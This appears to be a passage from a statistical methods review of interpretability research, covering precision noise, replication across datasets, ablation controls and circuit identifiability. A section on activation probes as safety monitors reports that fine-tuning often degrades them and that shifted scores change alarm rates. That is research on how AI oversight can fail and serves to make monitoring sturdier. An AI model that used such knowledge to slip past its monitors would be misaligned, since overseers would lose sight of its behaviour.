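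They note that this disagreement is larger than several of the effects they report, and conclude that a difference of five percentage points could be an artifact of precision. But the 11.6% disagreement counts changes in either direction, while an effect is a net change. Suppose 116 of 1,000 labels switch between "gave in" and "held firm", and each is equally likely to switch either way. The net change is then the sum of 116 random steps of +1 or −1, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{116} \approx 10.8$. The rate at which the model gives in therefore typically changes by about 1.1 percentage points.

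Their main effect was a drop of 4.8 points after they removed a direction from the model's activations. They measured it on 150 questions with four kinds of objection, which gave about 600 answers with the intervention and 600 without. If random changes of this kind affected both sets independently, the difference between the sets would typically move by about 2 points, which isn't negligible but is too small to explain the whole effect. The 95% interval of 1.2 to 8.3 points already includes this variation.

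A bias in one direction would be more serious. If bf16 made the model give in more often, most of the 116 changes could be in that direction, and the rate could move by up to 11.6 points. Aamir and Bin Adil report how many labels changed but not in which direction, so their figures can't rule this out. Khatri's probe verdicts changed about equally in both directions, but those are a different kind of measurement.

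Another measurement supports the calculation on a smaller scale. In *Factorized Context Attention*, Eltahir, Eyad and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions about novels, processing the inputs either eight at a time or one at a time. On 225 questions in bf16, the scores of the answer options differed by a median of 0.25 and at most 1.75 between the two settings. Five or six answers changed, depending on the method used to pick an answer from the scores. The changes went in both directions, and the net change was at most three questions. For six random changes, we would expect a net change of about $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$. When they repeated a batched run on 11 of the questions, the scores were identical, which confirms that batching caused the changes. They treat differences of up to three questions between methods as noise.

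Part of the 11.6% may also come from the grader. Two texts that have diverged may still give the same answer in different words, and the grader may label them differently. It may even label identical text differently, because it is a hosted model and its server probably processes requests in varying batches. Aamir and Bin Adil checked 200 of its labels against a human's, and 81.0% matched. This suggests that many answers were hard to classify, though it doesn't measure how consistent the grader is with itself.

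Grading the same fp32 answers twice would provide the missing baseline. If the two sets of labels agreed 95% of the time, for example, the grader could account for nearly half of the disagreement the paper attributes to arithmetic.

### Probes on quantized and fine-tuned models

Developers also use probes to monitor deployed models, and they may quantize or fine-tune a model after training the probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe prompts from similar safe ones. Duan then updated the models and applied the probes unchanged.

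Duan measured each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and counted a drop of 0.05 or more as large. Quantization caused a large drop in 1.9% of 840 tests and never pushed the AUC below 0.70, Duan's minimum for a usable probe. LoRA fine-tuning, which adds small trainable matrices to the model, caused a large drop in 43% of tests, and in 54% when the model had first been quantized to 4 bits. New probes trained on the updated models typically recovered about 98% of the loss, so the information was still there but in a slightly different direction.

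The 840 tests provide about as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent tests. They cover 28 combinations of model, monitor and quantization method, each tested on six layers, with five probes per layer that shared much of their training data. Duan's 95% interval for the rate under quantization, 1.2% to 3.1%, treats the tests as independent and is therefore probably too narrow, but it would have to be far wider to include the rate for fine-tuning.

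The small loss under quantization is compatible with the 15-degree rotation of the refusal direction Varshney found at 4 bits, because a slightly rotated probe can still separate two distant classes. But AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples. If quantization raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would raise more alarms. A developer would have to count changed classifications, as Khatri did, to find out whether a monitor still flags the same examples.

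### Choosing between fp32 and batch-invariant generation

Batch-invariant kernels make a result repeatable without making it more accurate. Running the model in fp32 makes the errors much smaller, though the generated text may still differ.

| Type of finding | Does it need fp32? | Does it need batch-invariant generation? |
|---|---|---|
| Average logit difference or probe accuracy on fixed prompts | Usually not, unless the logits are very large | No |
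| Length of a small change, or difference between nearly equal activations | Yes | No |
| Average rate over many generated answers | Only if a check on a subset shows a bias | No, but it needs error bars |
| What the model writes, or what a probe says about it, on one particular prompt | It helps | Yes, if others need to reproduce it |

Researchers who study probes on generated text can often avoid the problem without either remedy by generating each text once, saving it, and feeding it back to the model as a fixed input. The probe then reads the same tokens in every run, and Khatri's results for matching text suggest very few verdicts will change.

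This doesn't work when the question is how an intervention changes the text. Ablating an irrelevant head can swap two nearly tied tokens through rounding alone. If an ablation in bf16 changes 25% of responses within 20 tokens, rounding may explain the whole change, because Khatri got the same figure just by changing the batch size.

Batch-invariant generation would make this result more misleading, because two runs of the intact model would match exactly and the noise floor would appear to be zero. A better comparison is to ablate a random head and count how many responses change. The researcher can also measure the share of correct answers, or another quantity that can rise or fall, so that random changes largely cancel.

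## What does replication on several datasets add?

A researcher can measure an effect very accurately on one dataset without learning how much it varies between datasets. Repeating the measurement on other datasets helps to estimate that variation, although three or four datasets give only a rough estimate. Using more inputs from the same dataset or computing in fp32 doesn't help with this.

### From new names to a new model

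Huang's checks covered only some kinds of replication. The table lists the usual steps for replicating the claim that a head in GPT-2 small copies names.

| What changes | Example | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Draw | New names in the same sentences | The first result was not an accident of the sample |
| Paraphrase | "handed a drink to" for "gave a drink to" | The effect doesn't depend on the exact wording |
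| Template | A different sentence structure | The effect doesn't depend on one structure |
| Dataset | Sentences from novels instead of generated ones | The effect doesn't depend on how one team built its prompts |
| Subject area | Contracts or medical notes | The head does the same job in different kinds of text |
| Training seed | The same design, trained from another random start | Training of this kind tends to produce such a head |
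| Model family | Llama or Pythia | Such heads are not peculiar to one design and training set |

A finding that replicates on new text may not replicate on new networks, and vice versa. For example, every model might develop a name-copying head that stops mattering when the sentence is a question. A later step in the table also isn't always harder to pass. In Méloux and colleagues' circuit searches, paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits about as much as generating new datasets did.

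### The variance that more inputs can't reduce

Suppose a researcher draws $k$ datasets from some population of datasets and $n$ inputs from each. The effect on input $j$ of dataset $i$ is

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + b_i + e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect over the whole population, $b_i$ is the difference between dataset $i$'s own average and $\mu$, and $e_{ij}$ is the difference between this input's effect and its dataset's average. Let $T$ be the variance of $b_i$, between datasets, and $S$ the variance of $e_{ij}$, within them. Averaging the $n$ inputs of one dataset divides $S$ by $n$ but leaves $b_i$ as it was, because all those inputs share it. The dataset's average therefore has variance $T + S/n$. Averaging over $k$ independent datasets divides this by $k$:

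$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{T}{k} + \frac{S}{kn}.$$

The first term shrinks only with more datasets. The next table applies the same formula to templates, with a standard deviation of 0.12 logits between templates and 1 logit within them.

| Templates | Sentences per template | Total sentences | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.156 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.120 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.107 |
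| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.016 |

A hundred sentences spread over ten templates give a better estimate than 10,000 sentences from one template. The formula is the earlier one for paraphrases in different notation, with a correlation of $\gamma = T/(T+S)$ between inputs that share a template. Here that correlation is only 0.014, which few researchers would notice in their data, but it keeps the standard error of any single-template study above 0.12 logits, however many sentences the study uses.

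$T$ matters only if the claim extends beyond the templates tested. For a claim about only these ten templates, their differences are part of the quantity being measured, and the variance is just $S/(kn)$.

### Three datasets

Suppose that removing a head lowers the logit difference by 0.30, 0.22 and 0.05 on three datasets, each with 500 inputs and a standard deviation of 1 logit across inputs. The mean reduction is 0.19. The standard deviation across the three datasets is 0.128, so the standard error of the mean is $0.128/\sqrt3 \approx 0.074$.

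With only three results, the standard deviation is itself very uncertain. If the dataset averages follow a bell curve, its 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.80. To allow for this, statisticians replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with one from the *t* distribution, which for three results is 4.30. The 95% interval for the average effect over all such datasets is then

$$0.19 \pm 4.30 \times 0.074 \approx 0.19 \pm 0.32,$$

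or −0.13 to 0.51. It includes zero, even though the effect was positive on every dataset.

A reader who wants to use the head on a fourth dataset needs a prediction interval, which also allows for that dataset's own difference from the average:

$$0.19 \pm 4.30 \times 0.128 \times \sqrt{1+\tfrac13} \approx 0.19 \pm 0.63.$$

On this evidence, the effect on the fourth dataset could be anywhere between −0.44 and 0.82.

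If the researcher had pooled the 1,500 inputs into one sample, the interval would have been plus or minus 0.05. That interval is correct for the average over these three datasets, but many papers would present it as if it covered datasets in general. With ten datasets and the same spread, the interval for the mean across datasets in general would shrink to plus or minus 0.09. The prediction interval for a new dataset would still be plus or minus 0.30, and adding more datasets would not bring it below 0.25, because the datasets differ.

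Some researchers instead count how many datasets give an effect of the same sign. If a head had no consistent effect, each dataset would be equally likely to give a positive or a negative result, and five datasets would all agree with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$. This is above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so a sixth agreeing result is needed to pass the test. The sign test ignores the size of the effects, although five nearly identical effects would be much stronger evidence than five that range from 0.01 to 0.50.

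### Refuting a universal claim and supporting one

Three datasets are often enough to refute a claim about all datasets. The 95% interval for the third dataset runs from −0.04 to 0.14 logits, so the claim that the effect is at least 0.2 logits on every dataset is wrong. The results don't rule out the weaker claim that the effect is positive on every dataset.

Three successes support such a claim much less. If a mechanism operates on a share $p$ of all datasets, three randomly drawn datasets will all show it with probability $p^3$. That probability is still 5% when $p$ is 0.37, so three successes are compatible with a mechanism that is absent from most datasets. Ruling out a share below 90% would again take 29 successes in a row, as it did for Asiaee's digit networks.

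All this assumes that the researcher drew the datasets at random. Almost nobody does, because there is no list of all datasets to draw from. Researchers use datasets that are available, fit their format and suit the model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested each model only on tasks it performs reasonably well, as is customary. This makes sense, because a model that can't do a task may have no mechanism for it, but the results then apply only to tasks the model can do. Datasets chosen for convenience also tend to resemble one another, so their spread understates $T$ and both intervals above are too narrow.

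A researcher can list candidate datasets beforehand and sample from them at random, which gives the intervals a definite meaning, though only for that list. It is also reasonable to choose the datasets most likely to contradict the claim. The results then don't estimate an average, but passing one hard test that the researcher announced in advance is better evidence than passing three easy ones.

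### One neuron in four datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed early on, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, that a single dataset can badly mislead researchers. BERT is an older transformer that developers use to represent sentences rather than to write them. The team ran it on about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. For each last-layer neuron they studied, they read the ten sentences that activated it most, which is a common way of guessing what a neuron represents.

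The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels were about people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each dataset on its own suggested a clear interpretation. The smallest had 58,645 sentences, so small samples don't explain the differences, and a larger sample of Quora questions would presumably have shown the same pattern.

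The annotators did not know whether they were reading a neuron's top sentences or ten random ones. Both annotators of a set found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets, however, they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Randomly chosen directions also seemed meaningful 82% of the time.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the datasets occupy such different regions of BERT's activation space that a linear classifier could tell most of them apart, so a neuron's top sentences come from a different region for each dataset. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so the top ten often share a topic whatever the neuron responds to. Third, people see patterns that aren't there, some more readily than others. One annotator recorded 0.56 patterns per direction and another recorded 1.6.

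The team then looked for words that became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. On a single dataset, 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed one on all four. Those few are unlikely to be luck, because a random ordering would produce a steady trend in one dataset 1.7% of the time and in all four less than once in ten million. So BERT seems to have some directions whose meaning carries over between datasets, but a researcher with one dataset can't tell which they are. Because the experiments involved no interventions, they show that descriptions of neurons can fail to replicate but don't show how often causal effects fail to replicate.

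### Templates and variants of one task

Wu and colleagues found something similar for circuits. They searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, written in different templates for the same task. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Most circuit searches average over mixed templates, which would blend the two groups' circuits.

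Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach, since nobody can test every way of phrasing the task. As a warning, they describe using the circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and" on the sentence "The teachers the parent". On the second sentence, the full model gave the right verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one. With the borrowed circuit, it gave the right form 22 points less. They take this to mean that the circuit pushed the model towards the wrong form, but it may only have failed to push the model towards the right one. Everything outside the circuit runs on a corrupted sentence that calls for the other verb form, so even a circuit with no edges would be expected to favour the wrong form. The comparison doesn't show by how much.

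They also tested whether the templates would share a circuit in models trained with mostly zero weights, which have smaller circuits. The templates still had different circuits. In the sparse and dense models most alike in performance, circuits for different templates of a quotation-mark task had an average Jaccard index of 0.31 (sparse) and 0.37 (dense). Greater sparsity raised the overlap between templates, but also between unrelated tasks.

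Different edges can still carry out the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found when they varied the frequency of the tokens in a copying task. They repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, with common and rare nouns as subjects. Again the circuits had different edges in all five models, and edges found for one frequency band generally worked for the others. This doesn't contradict the finding of Wu and colleagues, who changed the sentence structure, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words.

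Rai and colleagues tested how well circuits work across larger changes. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, which differed in syntax, complexity or domain, and searched for a circuit on 600 prompts from each. They measured how well each circuit reproduced the model on 200 held-out prompts from another variant of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing only if it scored below that variant's own circuit by more than a noise floor, estimated by bootstrapping the test prompts.

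Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of 136 pairs of variants across three models, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. The one-way cases may mean that one mechanism contains the other, or that the two partly overlap. One task listed objects and the boxes they were in, then asked which object was in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions, where 1 means that it matches the full model, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, circuits for completing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions in all nine pairs.

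Structural overlap was a poor predictor of transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer.

The 136 pairs are less evidence than they seem, because they reuse the same variants and 101 of them come from the box task. The noise floor accounts only for variation from the choice of test prompts. A second circuit found using another 600 prompts from the same variant might also have fallen short. Without that null control, we can't tell how many of the failures come from the circuit search itself.

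Another of their experiments shows a risk of pooling datasets. A circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks apparently use different mechanisms. But a single circuit found on an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Most of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher who saw only the pooled result could easily take it for one general mechanism, so it is safer to find and score circuits on each dataset separately before combining anything.

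### Steering vectors on 36 datasets

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to make some behaviour more likely. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested such vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour or attitude. They computed each vector as the mean activation for answers that matched the behaviour minus the mean activation for answers that didn't. They measured its effect as the change in the logit difference between the two answers.

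Steering worked on average, but on about a third of the test prompts it moved the model away from the desired answer. This share ranged from 3% on some datasets to 50% on others. A team that tested only one dataset could therefore have concluded that the method was dependable or that it got the direction right no more often than chance, depending on which dataset it chose.

The vectors also illustrate why sampling can't reduce $T$. With 200 to 500 training examples, sampling error was very small, and drawing a new sample gave almost exactly the same vector, with a cosine above 0.99. But when the researchers kept the same examples and changed the format of the prompts, for instance by adding an instruction or five worked examples, vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 across formats.

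The seven formats gave different directions, but those directions steered about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. So the claim that steering works on a given dataset replicated across formats, but the claim to have found the direction for the behaviour didn't.

Braun and colleagues could also partly predict where steering would work. It was more reliable when the individual examples agreed on a direction and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along it. A researcher can check both before steering anything. For someone with a new dataset, these checks are more useful than a wide prediction interval, because they explain some of the variation between datasets, which the interval only measures. The evidence comes from one model and one steering method. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the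 master's thesis behind this work, Braun (2026) argues that a single direction is too simple to capture many behaviours, and cites earlier findings that vectors also work less well when the prompts differ from those used to compute them.

### Other seeds and sizes

A particular head in one model has no fixed counterpart in another, so researchers have to decide what would count as finding the same head in another model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways components in two models could match: in their function, when they emerge during training, their position, their relations to other components, or the region of weight space they occupy.

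Trott tested two of these on 1-back heads, which attend to the previous token. He used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training seeds each. He ran the networks on English stories at 16 points during training and measured how strongly every head attended to the previous token.

The heads appeared at about the same time in all the networks, around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' position varied much more, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Across these 36 networks, a claim about when such heads emerge would have replicated, but not one about which layer contains them.

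The timing result needs some caution. The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 across seeds and 0.95 across network sizes, but any two curves that rise once and then level off will correlate strongly. Trott measured only attention, and a head can attend to the previous token without affecting the output much. All 36 networks also belong to one family and learned from the same data, so they are closer to one observation than to 36 for a claim about language models in general.

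Trott points out that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models either, because companies and researchers build them for their own purposes. Even with random sampling, a small number of models would limit the conclusions. If a mechanism appeared in all of eight randomly drawn models, the number Aamir and Bin Adil used in their study of capitulation, 31% of models could still lack it.

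### What a failed replication means

Suppose again that removing a head lowers the logit difference by 0.30 on one dataset and by 0.05 on another. The researcher should first test whether the two effects differ from each other. Finding that one is statistically significant and the other isn't doesn't show this. With 500 inputs per dataset, the gap of 0.25 between the effects has a standard error of 0.063, so it is almost certainly real. With 50 inputs per dataset, the standard error is 0.2, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

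A real difference may still come from a false first result. If the researcher picked the head because its effect was the largest of 144, the winner's curse will have inflated the 0.30. Testing the head on a fresh sample from the first dataset can settle this. If the effect is now 0.06, the change of dataset had little to do with the failure to replicate.

If the fresh draw gives 0.30 again, the mechanism may be real but limited to certain inputs. The next step is to change one feature of the inputs at a time to find where the effect fades. In the box task, Rai and colleagues found that circuits transferred less well the further apart the two queried positions were. Such a gradual decline is hard to attribute to chance, and it indicates that the mechanism depends on position.

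It's also possible that the head does the same thing on both datasets but the measure behaves differently. Suppose the intact model's logit difference is 3.6 on the first dataset and 0.6 on the second, and removing the head lowers it by 0.3 and 0.05. The effect replicates as a share of the total, a twelfth in both cases, but not in logits. Either measure can be legitimate, but the researcher has to choose one before seeing the second dataset.

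Whether a circuit replicates can also depend on the size of its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components, such as feed-forward layers, with circuits made of single neurons. The component circuits recurred across examples of a task, but circuits for unrelated tasks contained largely the same feed-forward layers. Neuron circuits were far more specific to their task, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only a small part of each example's circuit. A finding could therefore replicate for components but not for neurons, and the replication for components would mean little because a different task would have produced nearly the same circuit. Running the search on an unrelated task is a useful null control for any replication that relies on overlap between circuits.

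### The case for narrow claims

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Prediction on arbitrary inputs would require evidence from many templates, datasets and subject areas, which few interpretability studies have. Practical goals can require much less. For example, a company that uses a probe to monitor one customer-service application only needs to know whether the probe works on that application's conversations, which it can sample directly.

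Narrow mechanisms are also easier to describe accurately. If a model handles two sentence structures in different ways, a single circuit for the whole task would blur the difference, but a separate circuit for each structure can be accurate. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before searching for circuits, then testing whether each group's circuit behaves differently from the others. Wu and colleagues go further and suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that the model handles with the same circuit.

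If that definition excludes every prompt on which a circuit fails, no result can count against the circuit. The definition is testable only if a researcher can say in advance which new prompts belong to the task, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to do this yet.

The main objection to narrow claims is that researchers may need too many of them. People can phrase a request in endlessly many ways, so a catalogue of circuits for particular templates might never cover what a deployed model encounters. How serious this is depends on how broad the mechanisms are. The circuits for repeated sequences suggest that some mechanisms work on prompts well beyond those used to find them, but researchers can only discover which ones do by testing them on other datasets.

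Stating the scope takes almost no work by comparison. For the running example, a researcher could write: "In GPT-2 small, mean-ablating this head lowers the logit difference by 0.30 on our 15 templates and by 0.05 to 0.22 on two other datasets." Researchers should record the intended scope before running the replications, because someone who narrows the claim after each failure can defend almost any result.

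## What can still be wrong when all three checks pass?

A study can use a million sentences, compute in fp32 and get the same answer on ten datasets, and still be wrong because its procedure measures something other than the claimed effect. For example, code that removes the wrong part of a layer does so on every input. Researchers need a different kind of test to find such an error, either a control in which the claimed mechanism is absent or a comparison with a rival explanation that predicts a different result.

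### What an average effect supports

Joshi and colleagues sort causal questions into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and argue that evidence at one level doesn't support claims at a higher one. The table applies these levels to a model's refusals.

| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations in this layer predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer produces the refusal |
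| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. Would a given change have made it refuse? | The change would have worked on this prompt | It would work on other prompts |

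Suppose removing an attention head lowers the logit difference between two names by 0.8 on average, and this result passes all three checks. It supports the claim that removing the head this way has that average effect on prompts like those tested. It doesn't show that the head is the mechanism for choosing the name, because other components may be able to do the same job. It also doesn't show that the head was necessary on any particular sentence, because the average would be the same if the drop were 1.6 on half the sentences and zero on the others.

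A researcher can run the same sentence through a neural network with and without the head, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. But Joshi and colleagues point out that to reach the third level, the researcher also has to specify what stays fixed. Later heads may compensate for the missing one. If the researcher lets them change, the model may still answer "Mary", and if the researcher freezes them at their original values, it may answer "John". Whether the head was necessary depends on which of these runs the claim is about.

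In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. They assigned levels to verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely, so the figure measures how the papers are worded, not how many findings are false.

### Removing the wrong part of a layer

The faulty ablation code that Huang found shows how an intervention can differ from its description. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers per token. The layer places these end to end in a list $z$ of 768 numbers, where each head has its own block $z^{(h)}$. It then multiplies the list by a matrix $W_O$, the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. The result is a sum with one term per head:

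$$a = W_O z = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} z^{(h)}.$$

Each term has 768 numbers, so every number in $a$ can contain a contribution from every head. Removing head $h$ requires setting $z^{(h)}$ to zero before the multiplication, which deletes one term of the sum. The faulty code instead set 64 numbers of $a$ to zero after the multiplication, which deleted a small part of each of the 12 terms and left most of head $h$'s term in place.

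Suppose a layer had only two heads, which output 2 and 1, and the projection returned their sum and difference, 3 and 1. Correctly removing the first head, by setting its output to zero, gives 1 and −1. Setting the projection's first result to zero instead gives 0 and 1, and that 1 still depends on the first head.

Huang measured the effect of each of the 144 heads on the copying task in both ways. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057 and shared none of their top five heads. On average, the two measurements of a head differed by 0.067 nats, more than twice the average effect of a randomly chosen head (0.029). In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001, and again the top fives did not overlap. Huang did not survey other projects, so nobody knows how common the mistake is.

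A short software test can catch errors in the intervention code. Before each experiment, Huang's code checks that the intervention sets the requested block of $z$ to zero, leaves all other blocks unchanged, and restores the original output when switched off.

### A measure that can't move

Even a correct ablation can appear to have no effect if the output measure is already at its limit. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's addition problems right. Its accuracy couldn't fall any further, so removing any head would have had an effect of exactly zero, however many problems were tested. On the copying task, its accuracy was 99.5%, and the average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, or a probability of about 44%. Removing one of the selected heads would typically lower that to about 29%, which may still be higher than the probability of any other word, so accuracy might not show this effect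 either.

This floor effect could also have produced a false finding. Any set of heads that lowered accuracy on copying would have seemed specific to copying, because accuracy on addition was already too low to drop further. Huang instead measured log-probability, which can fall in both tasks, and found that the five heads also mattered for addition.

Huang also tested whether five other heads would have done as well, using two kinds of matched control on the held-out examples. The first was 1,000 random sets of five heads, and the second was 1,000 sets that replaced each selected head with an unselected one from the same layer. The second control matters because three of the five selected heads are in the first layer, where any damage affects everything that follows. The average effect was 0.029 for the random sets and 0.051 for the same-layer sets, and none of the 2,000 control sets reached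 the selected heads' 0.412.

The heads' layer therefore doesn't explain the result. But the selected heads may write larger vectors to the residual stream than their neighbours do, and neither control accounts for that. Removing a larger vector could do more damage regardless of the information it carried.

### Any disturbance of the same size

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this explanation on MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which scan the image patches in sequence and carry information forward in an internal state. They mean-ablated each block, replacing its output with its average output. This is equivalent to adding a vector $\Delta$, the average output minus the actual output, to the residual stream. As a control, they added the entries of $\Delta$ in shuffled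 order, so (3, 0, −1) might become (0, −1, 3). The shuffled vector has the same length and is added at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

On 50,000 images in fp32, removing a single block from the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the control with shuffled vectors lowered it by almost the same amount. The difference between the two, averaged over the 12 blocks, was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. Removal did significantly more damage than the control for only one block.

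Removing an attention block lowered performance by 0.49 points on average, compared with 0.18 for a Mamba block. This difference doesn't establish that attention contributes more, because the control showed that the network was also more sensitive to shuffled vectors at the positions of the attention blocks. The Mamba blocks always come first within a stage of the network, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a block's type from the effect of its position.

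The average difference makes the result look stronger than it is. Kousar and Zia ran the same test on two classifiers without Mamba blocks, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, to check that it could detect real content. It did in individual blocks, where the real ablation was up to 4.2 points worse than its control in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point worse in Swin-T. But in other blocks the control was worse, so the averages over all blocks were again close to zero (−0.11 and 0.07). Ablating MambaVision's blocks also does little damage, which leaves little room for a difference. As a share of that damage, the difference between real and shuffled ablations was 20% in MambaVision, close to the 24% in Swin-T, compared with 91% in DeiT-Small.

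A shuffled vector can also be an unfair control. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Shuffling can move large values into channels that normally hold small ones, which may disturb a network more than the ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore repeated the MambaVision test with a second control that kept every value in its channel and flipped the signs of about half of them. It gave nearly the same average difference, −0.005 points.

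MambaVision's blocks may still compute something useful. When the researchers removed all six attention blocks together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled vectors. The blocks apparently compensate for one another, so removing them one at a time shows little of what they contribute together.

### Findings in an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for testing many spots. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on an untrained BERT model with random weights. Some patterns in its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe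 could classify the reviews more accurately than guessing.

Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations, as it would for the 144 inert heads, but it doesn't explain why the probe works. Even a random network gives every word its own vector, so "wonderful" and "terrible" remain distinguishable, and a probe can learn which vectors occur in positive reviews.

The paper therefore proposes comparing each finding with the results of the same method on randomised networks, not with chance. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network and $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$ are the scores on $B$ randomised ones, the p-value is

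$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 randomised networks the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough for the conventional threshold.

Three probing experiments, each with 100 randomised networks, show how much the baseline matters. In the first, probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of a trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomised networks in any layer. In the second, probes for parts of speech beat those on randomised networks only in the middle layers.

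The third experiment probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places. Its controls kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the activations explained about 38% after passing through random layers. By the end of the network, the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so they add some geographical structure, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

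A probe that fails this test may still be detecting real information. Parts of speech are largely predictable from the words themselves, and according to the paper, this information survives random layers. The test only measures whether training the network added something the probe can use. A non-significant result, such as the one for sentiment, doesn't prove that training added nothing.

For interventions, a fully random network can be too weak a control. An untrained GPT-2 has no preference for the right name, so removing a head can't take that preference away. The paper lists milder controls, such as randomising a single block, rotating the activations at the layer under study or using a partly trained version of the model. These controls test different things, so a researcher has to choose one that lacks the claimed mechanism and otherwise resembles the original model as closely as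 possible.

The paper argues that better methods may not solve the problem without more statistics, because many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are themselves statistical remedies. It also argues that even if a network implements one particular algorithm, researchers looking for it would still need evidence that singles it out.

A third objection, and the hardest to dismiss, is that an explanation only has to be useful. A probe that catches harmful requests on new data is useful even if it fails the test. The reply is that usefulness also has to be measured against a control. If a probe on a random network catches just as many requests, a simple word-based filter might be enough. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them.

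### Several explanations that fit equally well

An explanation can beat every random control and still be one of many that fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of this non-identifiability. A model takes an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals $X$.

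Setting $A$ to 0 changes nothing, because $B$ still carries the input, and removing $B$ alone changes nothing either. Both nodes have an average effect of exactly zero, which will replicate on any dataset, but removing both destroys the behaviour. A circuit search could return either node, because each reproduces the model perfectly on its own. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, since they are the same size.

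Testing more inputs can't distinguish the candidate circuits, because there are only two inputs and every candidate gives the correct output for both. The researcher has to intervene in a way that makes the candidates' predictions differ. The table shows what each circuit predicts when $X$ is 0 and the researcher forces one node to 1. The full model outputs 1 in both cases.

| Circuit | Ordinary inputs | $A$ forced to 1 | $B$ forced to 1 |
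|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ only | Correct | 1 (correct) | 0 (wrong) |
| $B$ only | Correct | 0 (wrong) | 1 (correct) |
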